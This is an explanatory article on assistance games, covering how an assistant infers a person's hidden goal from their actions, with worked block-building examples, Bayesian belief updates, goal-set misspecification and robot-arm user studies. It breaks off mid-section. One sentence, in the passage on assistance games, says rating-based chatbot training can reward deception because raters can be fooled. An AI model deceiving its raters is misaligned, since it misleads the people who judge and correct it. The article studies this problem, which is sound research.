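# Inferring a Person's Hidden Goal from Their Actions, and Helping Without Acting on a Wrong Guess

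## The problem of helping someone whose goal is not stated

Assistance with a hidden goal means helping a person without knowing what they are trying to do. Suppose someone sets a block on a table and reaches for a second, while an assistant, such as a robot arm or a program, watches with blocks of its own. Only the person knows what the finished structure will look like. The assistant can wait to see where more blocks go, ask about the goal, or place a block itself and risk having to remove it.

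Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant of this kind for the block-building video game Minecraft. In one episode, the assistant watched a player outline a house and then dug the foundation. In another, it built the walls too tall. After the player broke one block, the assistant broke the others that were too high. The same problem comes up when a computer user is looking for a folder, or when a programmer has tests in mind that the code should pass but hasn't written them down.

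Here, the *principal* is the person who receives the help and knows the goal. The *assistant* is the AI system or robot that helps without observing the goal.

### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a decision problem for two players who share one reward, but only the principal knows what the reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that most later work follows. The table lists the game's parts and illustrates them with a small building task.

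| Part of the game | Symbol | In the building task |
|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | every arrangement of blocks on the table |
| Principal's actions | $A^P$ | place a block beside the last one, or on top of it |
| Assistant's actions | $A^A$ | the same two moves, or wait |
| Transition rule | $T$ | a block stays where it lands |
| Hidden goal parameter | $\theta \in \Theta$ | a wall, a tower or a staircase |
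| Prior over goals | $P_0$ | wall 0.5, tower 0.3, staircase 0.2 |
| Shared reward | $R$ | high for a block that belongs in the structure, low for one that has to come out |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | how much a later reward counts against an earlier one |

Before the first move, chance draws a starting state and a goal from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the principal sees which goal came up. The players then act, both observe what happened, and both receive the same reward $R(s, a^P, a^A; \theta)$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the two move at the same moment. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) they take turns and the principal goes first, which suits the building task better. Either way, the aim is a pair of strategies that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

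$$J(\pi_P, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^P_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $\pi_P$ is the principal's strategy, which can depend on $\theta$, and $\pi_A$ is the assistant's strategy, which can depend only on the history of states and moves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the assistant an incentive to learn and the principal an incentive to teach, because the pair does better when the assistant has the right goal. The formula contains no separate reward for either. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate the answers and the system learns to produce answers that rate well. That method can reward deception, because a rater can be fooled. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the principal's true goal, regardless of what the principal thinks of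 the help.

An assistant that has only the prior and starts building a wall will be wrong half the time. Placing a single block beside the first one is more likely to help, because both a wall and a staircase need that block, and their combined probability is 0.7. The block would still be in the way of a tower. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) describe both strategies, helping with the most likely goal and helping with many goals at once. They also mention asking the person, which they note is often difficult because people and computers lack a common language.

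### From a game to a planning problem

If the assistant knew that the principal wanted a tower, it would face a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of planning. In an MDP, the planner sees the current state and picks an action, and the next state depends only on that state and action. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the planner cannot see part of the state. It has to work from a probability distribution over the hidden part, called its *belief*.

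An assistance game has two decision-makers and a POMDP has one, so something has to take the principal's place. That is the job of the *human model*, an assumption about how likely a person is to take each action, given a goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2006), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, called the result an "assistant POMDP", a name that Fern and colleagues kept in a conference paper of 2007 with the same title. They build it as follows:

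1. Each state of the new problem is a pair, made of the visible state of the world and the principal's goal. In the building task, every arrangement of blocks appears three times, once for each structure.
2. The goal half of the pair never changes during an episode.
3. Only the assistant chooses actions. When it waits, the human model supplies the principal's next move at random, with the probabilities that belong to the true goal. The principal has become part of the environment, much like the weather.
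4. The assistant observes the blocks and the principal's moves, and never the goal.

Only the goal is hidden, so the assistant's belief is a distribution over goals. In the building task, this belief is three probabilities, which start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and are updated by Bayes' rule after each of the principal's moves. If the human model depends only on the goal and the blocks now on the table, the assistant doesn't need to remember the order in which the blocks were placed, because the three probabilities already capture everything the history revealed about the goal. Planning then means choosing an action for each combination of blocks and belief. A move can both add a useful block and put the assistant in a position to learn more about the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that, for any fixed human model, finding the assistant's best response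 in an assistance game amounts to solving a POMDP.

Fern and colleagues tested how much such an assistant helps real people in a study of twelve graduate students. The fuller journal version (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a grid of 49 squares with doors between them, in which each student had to fetch wood, food or gold. After every move by the student, the assistant could open one door. The two planning methods tested cut the students' actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%. Inferring the goal from behaviour therefore provided a good part of the benefit of knowing it. However, opening a wrong door did not set the student back, so the study measured the benefit of good guesses but hardly tested the harm from bad ones.

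The experimenters also told the students which object to fetch. In earlier informal trials, Fern and colleagues had let people choose, and some changed their minds halfway. Step 2 of the construction rules out such changes.

### Watching, and being watched

One source for the human model is the study of how people read each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts from the principle of rationality, the expectation that people choose efficient means to their ends. *Inverse planning* uses this principle to infer a person's goal by finding which goal would have made their actions a sensible plan. People are not perfectly efficient, so the model includes a number, beta, often called the *rationality parameter*, which sets how reliably the person picks the best available action.

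Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. While the path so far was the shortest route to both A and B, they rated the two about equally. Once the dot moved one step past the wall towards A or B, they could tell which it was heading for. When the wall had a gap and the dot went around it instead of through, participants lowered their rating of B early, because a dot heading for B would have taken the short cut. The inverse planning model predicted that they would draw this conclusion from a move the dot had not made.

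The version of the model that best matched the participants allowed the goal to change along the way. People seem to expect others to change goals as they act, a habit that Fern and colleagues had to design their experiment to prevent.

The participants in the maze study only watched, so their task resembles *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that uses a record of someone's behaviour to infer the reward they were maximising. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in building an assistant that infers a reward from demonstrations and then acts on it. The first is that the assistant may adopt the reward as its own. A robot that watches a person in the morning will then try to get coffee for itself. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell extended the example to a robot that washes its own face, when it would be more useful for it to make the coffee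 while the person washes. This flaw is fairly easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of its own copy of that reward.

The second, deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts without considering an observer. A person who knows that a robot is learning from them has good reason to act differently. For example, quickly making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. It would be better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try.

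Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. The principal makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot sees which ones, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the principal and a staple $1-\theta$. A principal with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes the principal is acting alone would then infer that $\theta$ is anywhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the principal instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The principal gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second. In the game's optimal solution, principals with any $\theta$ between about 0.446 and 0.554 make one of each.

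*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore makes the person a player. Hadfield-Menell described the resulting game, called CIRL, to Filan as the simplest base case of an assistance game. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model has the same reward structure but treats the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits and no incentive to teach. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a special case within CIRL, the assistant's best response to a person who behaves as if no assistant were there.

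An assistant also differs from a learner that studies finished demonstrations because it acts before it has finished learning, so its own actions become part of the evidence. The Minecraft assistant learned the right wall height only because it had built the walls too high and the player reacted. A recording of someone building a house alone would not include that correction.

Treating the principal as a player makes the mathematics somewhat harder. Cooperative games in which each player holds private information are generally far harder than POMDPs, but in CIRL the only private information is the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies again reduces to a POMDP, with no more hidden states than there are combinations of world state and goal. The assistant's belief is still all that the pair needs to remember. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*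 stresses that what a move reveals now depends on the principal's whole strategy, including what the principal would have done with a different goal. The proof also assumes that the two can agree on their strategies before the goal is drawn. Real people already have their own habits, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality". Laidlaw and colleagues, like Fern and colleagues before them, therefore choose a human model first and look for the assistant's best response to it.

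### How hard optimal help is

The best way to help can be too hard to compute in practice, even with a fixed and perfectly accurate human model. In 2010, in what they believed to be the first formal study of the question, Fern and Tadepalli considered whether an assistant has a strategy whose expected reward reaches a given target within a limited number of steps. They proved that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, even when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that every action has one certain result. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

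No known method finds the best plan for every problem of this kind without computing time growing impractically fast as the problems get larger. Making the physical world predictable makes POMDPs in general easier, but it does not help here because the assistant can still predict the person's moves only as probabilities.

Fern and colleagues' proof turns a known hard problem into a problem of assistance. The known problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true when it states that for every value of $x_1$ there is a value of $x_2$ such that for every value of $x_3$, and so on, all of a list of clauses hold. Let each clause be a possible goal, and let the principal secretly pick one. The principal sets the "for every" variables by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables. At the end both receive 1 if the secret clause holds and 0 otherwise. The assistant can be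 certain of the full reward exactly when the formula is true, so a fast way to compute optimal help would also be a fast way to decide such formulas.

The principal in this proof chooses moves by coin toss, and they reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the knowledge. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological". Someone stacking blocks reveals the goal much sooner, and with three structures and a handful of blocks a computer can try every plan. The theorem rules out a general method that is both fast and exact. Practical assistants approximate, and where the principal can ignore unwanted help, a simple short-sighted rule is provably close to optimal.

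*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the version of the game in which the principal adapts too. A principal and an assistant play many short rounds, and the goal may change from one round to the next. The principal's move both earns reward and signals the goal, so the two players have to work out a code as they play. The number of possible strategy pairs grows very fast, from 32 with three goals and two moves per player to $10^{30}$ with twenty goals and ten moves each. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This limit holds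 even when a single planner chooses both players' strategies.

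## Choosing which goals to consider

Before an assistant can infer a person's goal, its designer has to decide which goals it will treat as possible. This list is the *goal set*, $\Theta$. In the building task, it contains a wall, a tower and a staircase. Suppose the person is instead building an arch, which is two columns with a gap between them and a block across the top.

Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have made the observed moves, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

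$$P(\theta \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{P(\text{moves} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in \Theta} P(\text{moves} \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The arch is not on the list, so its prior is zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. The arch would still have zero probability even if the person finished both columns and held the last block over the gap.

Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 divides all of the probability among the goals on the list, even if the person's actual goal is missing. Suppose the person is building an arch, which is not one of the three structures listed. The first column of an arch looks like a tower. If the human model gives "block on top" a probability of 0.9 when the goal is a tower and 0.1 when it is anything else, two such moves raise the belief in a tower from 0.30 to 0.97. The person then starts the second column by setting a block down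 one space away, which makes little sense for any of the three listed structures. If this move has a probability of 0.02 under each of them, the 0.02 cancels out in the rescaling and the belief in a tower stays at 0.97. The assistant then adds a fourth block to the first column, which was already finished.

Tracking uncertainty over a set of candidate goals does not protect against the person's real goal being missing from the set. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

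Most work on the subject assumes a complete list of possible goals. In *goal recognition*, the field that infers an agent's goal from its actions, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the problem as identifying the true goal from a finite set of candidates. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a closed, known set as the standard formulation, and its method trains a separate model for each goal, so adding a goal requires more training and storage.

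### What a missing goal does to the user

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows the arch problem on a simulated robot arm. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot while the robot infers the goal and adds its own movements. The robot's model included only two target positions, and the experimenters steered the arm along the best path to a third. Neither listed target explained the movement well, but one fit better than the other, and the probability the robot assigned to it quickly went to 1. If the robot's share of control had been proportional to that probability, the user would have had no control.

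Eleven people then steered the arm from a keyboard. When the task was missing from the list, a standard method that takes over as the arm nears the most likely target required more effort from them and produced larger errors than a method that could reduce its assistance. In one such task, pouring from a cup, the standard method moved the arm to the wrong place for some users and kept them from pouring. Its movements were smooth and efficient, but those measures mean little when the goal is wrong.

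### Adding "none of these"

The simplest fix is to add "something else" to the list of goals. In this example, it gets a prior of 0.05, the priors of the other three goals shrink to make room, and the assistant assumes that a person with an unlisted goal is equally likely to put the next block on top, beside the last one or across a gap. After the two blocks on top, the tower has a probability of 0.95 and "something else" has a probability of 0.02. After the block across the gap, the tower's probability drops to 0.70 and that of "something else" rises to 0.28. The assistant still doesn't know that the person wants an arch, but it has a reason to wait before placing its next block.

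Bobu and colleagues reach a similar result without an extra entry, by using beta, the rationality parameter, as a measure of fit. Their robot arm carries a cup, and a person can push it to correct its path. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's possible objectives include distance to the table and nothing about distance to people. The push happens to lower the arm a little, so an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table. The method of Bobu and colleagues compares the push with the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount:

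$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down, so $u_H$ and $u_H^*$ would have taken similar effort and $\hat\beta$ would have been high. Most of the effort in a sideways push does nothing to lower the cup, so $\hat\beta$ is low and the robot barely changes its objective.

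Recordings of 12 people correcting a real robot arm supported this. Estimates of beta were significantly higher when the correction concerned something on the robot's list. In a further study with 12 participants, the method reduced unintended learning when the correction concerned something off the list, and performance did not differ significantly when the correction concerned something on the list. The method only reduces how much the robot learns from corrections that its list can't account for, and doesn't identify what is missing from the list.

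Zurek and colleagues also let the arm learn new goals. Their arm estimates a separate beta for each listed goal from the whole movement so far. If all the estimates are low, it gives the user full control to demonstrate the new task. After five demonstrations, the arm adds the task to its list. Participants then needed less effort than they did without help.

Low beta is an ambiguous signal, however, because a very clumsy person pursuing a listed goal can look just like a skilled person pursuing an unlisted one, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge. A longer list creates a different problem, which *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) calls more fundamental. The more a goal set can express, the more easily some wrong goal in it explains what the person does. If the building list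 includes "two towers", every move towards an arch fits that goal well until the last block goes across the top. Only more, and more varied, input from the person will expose the mistake.

### Letting the actions suggest the goals

People guessing someone's goal seldom work from a list of possible goals. Someone who sees a friend walk to the kitchen might think of a snack or a cup of tea, then stop considering tea when the friend opens the fridge. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of guessing in a game called Block Words, in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word they are spelling. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks in a round can spell between 145 and 807 such words.

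After each move, the model completes the letters stacked so far into a few candidate words, using statistics of which letters tend to follow which. It then uses Bayesian filtering to weight the candidates. The weight of each new word depends on how common the word is and how sensible all the moves so far would have been for someone spelling it. The model divides this weight by the probability of proposing the word, so that a word doesn't gain weight merely by being easy to propose. It reweights older candidates by the latest move, then resamples the collection down to a fixed size, which tends to remove the unlikely ones. For example, if *i* goes on top of *n* and *k*, the model may propose "pink". If *t* then goes on top of *p*, "pink" still completes the stacked letters, but nobody spelling it would bury the *p*, so it drops out.

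The table compares this method with one that tests every possible word and one that proposes words without testing them. The two methods that sample words keep ten candidates, and the two that test words use the same fast planner.

| Method | Seconds per observed move | Average probability given to the true word |
|---|---|---|
| Check every word | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Propose, then test | 0.26 | 0.178 |
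| Propose only | 0.0008 | 0.139 |

Proposing goals and testing them was therefore about as accurate as using the full list, and it took a small fraction of the time. Its guesses were also the closest to those of 100 human participants, although the participants' guesses resembled one another more than they resembled the model's.

Both the people and the model had trouble with "chump". The moves also suited "jump" and "hump", and most participants didn't think of the right word until the last step. The model did no better with two candidates, while the exhaustive method gave "chump" a noticeable probability two moves earlier. A goal that nobody has proposed yet is left out of consideration, like one the designer omitted, but it can still be proposed later, perhaps too late to be useful.

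Some proposals also account for people who add to their goals as they go. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that the original assistance game needs its goals listed in advance and fixed throughout. Their version replaces the single hidden goal with a set of goals that can grow and shrink. For example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines it to a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. Because exact inference is infeasible in such a game, Ma and colleagues use a language model to propose, remove and rank goals, which doesn't guarantee an optimal result.

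When a complete list of possible goals is available, giving it up leads to more mistakes. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the person always wanted one of 30 recipes. A robot that had the list took an average of 1.92 mistaken steps per session. The same method took 4.90 when it had no list and relied on a language model to suggest dishes. Letting the robot ask questions reduced these figures to 1.64 and 4.10. A list is therefore the better choice for a machine with thirty functions. A real kitchen has no complete list, though, and the simulation didn't test what happens when someone wants a dish that the list leaves out.

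### A robot arm with a changing goal set

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, combine open-ended proposals with a rule for stepping back. Their system helps a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick. It is a *particle filter*, the same family of methods as the Block Words model: it keeps a weighted collection of guesses, called particles, and each particle is a possible goal. It works as follows:

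1. Software turns the camera image into a written description of the scene. A language model receives the description, along with the goals the person has already completed or rejected, and runs many times in parallel to propose what the person may want next, such as "open the oven".
2. The language model groups proposals that name the same action and object in different words.
3. The system goes through the proposals one by one and estimates *coverage*, the probability that another proposal would fall into an existing group. It stops when coverage reaches 0.95. Goals with only one proposal drop out, and the rest start with probabilities in proportion to the size of their groups.
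4. As the person moves the joystick, the system compares the direction with the movement it would make for each goal, and shifts its belief towards the goals that match. No goal can go above 0.95, which keeps the belief from settling on one goal for good.
5. Once the belief in a goal passes 0.8, the arm starts to help. Its command is then one tenth the system's and nine tenths the person's. If the joystick points away from the movement for every goal, the system selects none, returns full control to the person and takes the mismatch into account in its next proposals.

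The coverage estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of groups that contain exactly one. Imagine the system at the building table. After ten proposals it has five walls, three towers, one staircase and one arch. Two groups have a single member, so coverage is $1 - 2/10 = 0.80$ and it continues. After twenty it has nine walls, six towers, four staircases and still one arch. Coverage is now $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$, so it stops, discards the arch and starts with beliefs of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 in the other three.

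The arch is back at zero, even though the rule worked as designed. Coverage measures whether the language model has begun to repeat itself, not whether the list contains the person's goal, so a model that rarely proposes arches can reach 95% coverage without one. The estimate is also unreliable when there are few proposals, since the formula, taken literally, gives full coverage after two identical ones.

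Much therefore depends on step 5. Its test is lenient, because the system rejects all the goals only if the joystick points more than 90 degrees away from the planned movement for every one of them. A person heading for an unlisted object near a listed one may never trigger it. The low blending weight limits how much a wrong guess affects the arm. If the person pushes left at full speed and the system pulls right at full speed, the arm still moves left at 80% of full speed ($0.9 - 0.1$).

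Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 participants from their campus, six of whom had experience with robots. Each used the arm for household tasks on a table, under four conditions:

- The person steered the arm without help.
- SAPS, a system by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended the person's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy. Participants told it their goal aloud.
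- Casper, a system by Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Casper*, inferred the goal from the person's steering, asked for confirmation and then carried out the whole step by itself.
- The particle filter inferred the goal and helped continuously.

In the first two scenes, the particle filter and Casper had ready-made skills for the tasks, and SAPS had extra training on them. The particle filter completed a higher share of tasks within the 90-second limit than Casper or SAPS, and its total time was lower. It also inferred the goal correctly more often than Casper, which lost time because users had to override its wrong guesses until it found the right one. Compared with steering unaided, using the particle filter gave a similar success rate and total time but reduced the time people spent at the controls.

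No system had any preparation for the third scene. Participants repeated its tasks three times with the particle filter, which wrote and corrected its own skills based on their steering. They had to do everything themselves on the first attempt, but all of them succeeded by the third, compared with about 67% with SAPS. Some of that gain may come from practice, since participants got three attempts only with the particle filter.

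Eleven of the 12 users preferred the particle filter, and the other preferred no help. Eight ranked SAPS last. Users complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal."

Casper had done much better in its developers' own study. Liu and colleagues tested it with 13 people and a mobile robot and measured 88.9% success, against 76.4% for unaided steering, and users were more satisfied with it. Casper also has a safeguard against premature guesses. It runs its model several times and makes a suggestion only when enough of the answers agree. But the two studies used different tasks, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Fu and colleagues ran both Casper and their own system on GPT-OSS-120B. SAPS also beat unaided steering in its developers' study of 14 people, by 77.4% to 34.5% on a real robot. The ranking of the three systems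 is uncertain because the studies were small and each system came out ahead in its own developers' study. The complaint about interruptions is easier to trust because the recorded times show the same delay.

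## Updating the belief from actions and words

Once the assistant has a goal set, its belief changes with every move the person makes. Bayes' rule can work one move at a time, with the belief after each move serving as the prior for the next:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief before the move, $s_t$ is the arrangement of blocks, and $a_t$ is the person's move. The sign $\propto$ means that the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. The factor $P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$ is the human model. In the arch example, it was a pair of assumed probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, but an assistant that has to interpret moves in thousands of arrangements needs a formula to compute such probabilities.

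### The Boltzmann likelihood

Most work uses the *Boltzmann rule*, also known as softmax:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the *action value*, the total reward that someone with goal $\theta$ can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Actions with higher value are more probable, but every action has some probability, so a single odd move never rules out a goal. The rationality parameter, beta, sets how strongly value affects the choice. When beta is near zero, choices are close to random. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats beta as an index of how consistently a person decides.

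In the building task, let each move cost one unit. A block in the wrong place then costs two moves, one to place it and one to take it away. Someone building a wall, which here is a single row, loses nothing by putting the next block beside the last one and loses two moves by putting it on top. Only the difference between the two values matters, so with beta at 1 the probability of "beside" is

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-2}} = 0.881$$

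For a tower, the costs are reversed, so "beside" has a probability of 0.119. A staircase needs blocks in both places, so each move has a probability of 0.5.

Now the person puts a block beside the first. Multiplying each goal's prior probability by the probability of this action under that goal gives $0.5 \times 0.881 = 0.440$ for the wall, $0.3 \times 0.119 = 0.036$ for the tower and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.100$ for the staircase. Dividing each product by their sum gives updated probabilities of about 0.76, 0.06 and 0.17. If the person puts another block beside the last one, the probabilities become 0.88, 0.01 and 0.11.

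The next table repeats the calculation for other values of beta and adds a case in which the second block goes on top. Each cell gives the belief in a wall, a tower and a staircase, in that order.

| Beta | Beside | Beside, then beside | Beside, then on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59, 0.22, 0.19 | 0.68, 0.15, 0.17 | 0.49, 0.30, 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.06, 0.17 | 0.88, 0.01, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.24, 0.37 |
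| 3 | 0.83, 0.00, 0.17 | 0.91, 0.00, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.96 |

Beta matters most when the moves are mixed. When beta is 3, someone building a wall or a tower would almost never make one of the two moves, so the belief in a staircase rises to 0.96. When beta is 1, a mistake is still a reasonable explanation, and the wall is still the most likely goal by a small margin. If the person wanted a tower and misplaced the first block, a beta of 3 gives the true goal a probability of 0.01.

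A higher beta helps much less in telling a wall from a staircase when the person places both blocks beside the last one. Someone building a staircase makes that move half the time, however careful they are, so each such move can at most double the odds of a wall against a staircase. The assistant would learn the goal sooner if the person chose between equally good moves in order to inform it, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

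As *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a value of beta is meaningless without the unit of reward, because the formula uses only the product of beta and a difference in value. If each move takes five seconds, a person whose beta is 1 when the designer counts moves has a beta of 0.2 when the designer counts seconds.

According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat beta as one fixed number for the overall noise in a person's feedback. If the assistant instead gives beta its own prior and updates it together with the goal, it also learns how reliable this person is.

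To allow for people who change their minds, Baker and colleagues add a second number to the rule, the probability that the person switches goals after an action. When this probability is zero, the goal is fixed and early moves count as much as late ones, but when it is close to 1, only the latest moves matter.

Suppose that after every move there is a one-in-four chance that the person draws a new goal from the prior. After the person places ten blocks side by side, the estimated probability that they are building a tower is still about one in a hundred. If the goal were fixed, the probability would be about one in a billion, and the person would have to stack many blocks before it rose back.

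### Where the action values come from

The Boltzmann rule requires a value for every available action under every goal, so the assistant has to solve a planning problem for each goal. For the tower, a planner counts the moves that remain after placing a block on top and after placing one beside it, then does the same for the wall and the staircase. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, each step carries a penalty equal to its length until the dot reaches its goal. Dynamic programming computes the values by finding the route with the lowest total penalty from every square.

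What an action reveals about a person's goal depends on the rules the planner works with. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins et al., 2023) gives a simple example. Alice wants one of three trophies, and she picks up a red key. If keys open doors of their own colour and only the bronze trophy is behind a red door, she probably wants bronze. If keys open only doors of a different colour, and gold and silver are behind a green door, the same red key suggests she wants gold or silver. NIPE takes such rules from a description in ordinary language, which a language model translates into code. It then uses a planner and Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

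The planning takes a lot of computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the standard approach on a cybersecurity puzzle with 20 possible goals and about $10^{30}$ states. After five hours of preparation, the computed values were still so poor that every goal stayed at its starting probability of 0.05.

### People who plan only a few steps ahead

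The Boltzmann rule has a second weakness, which faster computers would not fix. It assumes that the person knows the value of each action and sometimes picks a worse one by chance, but real mistakes often come from not looking far enough ahead. For example, someone might walk past a key, reach a locked door and have to go back for it.

*Sequential inverse plan search*, the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, models a person who plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

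1. The person searches for a route to the goal but gives up after a limited number of steps of thought. The limit is random. With the main settings, the search examines 38 situations on average.
2. The search prefers situations that look close to the goal, with some randomness. It may end at a promising halfway point instead of the goal itself.
3. The person carries out this partial plan. When it runs out, or something unexpected happens, the person draws a new limit and searches again.

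To infer the goal, the assistant runs this model forwards many times in a particle filter, like the one for Block Words. Here each particle is a guess at both the goal and the plan so far, and it gains weight when its predicted path matches what the person did. The assistant extends a guessed plan only when the person's behaviour has reached the end of that plan, which avoids working out a full plan for every goal in advance. In difficult cases, a repair step can bring back a discarded goal or revise a guessed plan from the point where it went wrong.

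Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show the effect in a maze with three gems, where each key can open only one door. In one episode, a player takes a key, ignores a second one, opens a door and then turns back for the key left behind. The method at first rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal, then switches to the blue gem, the true goal, when the player turns back. A Boltzmann model keeps a high probability on yellow well after the turn, because it treats a few backward steps as random.

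In another episode, the player wastes the only key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem and can no longer reach the gem. Sequential inverse plan search still infers that the goal is blue, because a short-sighted player who wanted that nearby gem would head straight for it. The Boltzmann model ends with red as the most likely goal. Another standard method, which compares the length of the person's route with the shortest one, assumes that people never make their own goals impossible, so it goes back to treating all three gems as equally likely.

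Eight people also guessed the goal in ten such episodes, though this was only a pilot study. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.89 with those of sequential inverse plan search and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann model.

The next table covers larger tests on simulated behaviour, both efficient and inefficient. It shows the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first when three quarters of the behaviour was visible, with the average computing time per step in brackets. The last column is for a Boltzmann model that received all the test episodes beforehand, which would be impossible for a live assistant.

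| Task | Goals | Sequential inverse plan search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 (2.6 s) | 0.92 (0.2 s) | 0.86 (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.9 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.0 s) |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 0.91 (4.2 s) | 0.56 (64 s) | 0.96 (2.1 s) |
| Cybersecurity | 20 | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.0 s) |

In the taxi task, which has only 125 states, the ordinary Boltzmann model was faster and more accurate than sequential inverse plan search, but it couldn't handle the larger tasks. The route-comparison method was more accurate than either. At the same point it ranked the true goal first in every case except the less efficient episodes with doors and keys, where it did so 83% of the time. However, it took up to 30 times as long as sequential inverse plan search. The advantages of sequential inverse plan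 search are therefore its speed and its handling of failed plans, though in most of these tasks a plan can't fail permanently.

Five people then each produced 30 episodes of behaviour. The method ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases with doors and keys (33% by chance) and 73% with lettered blocks (20% by chance). Accuracy fell furthest with lettered blocks, from 87% to 43%, when simulated players used a cruder estimate of their distance from the goal than the model assumed. In the maze, it fell from 73% to 53% when simulated players gave up their searches much sooner than assumed.

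### Treating an instruction as part of a plan

People also talk while they work, and what they say is often incomplete. Someone sets three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request gives no number, but the plates suggest three of each.

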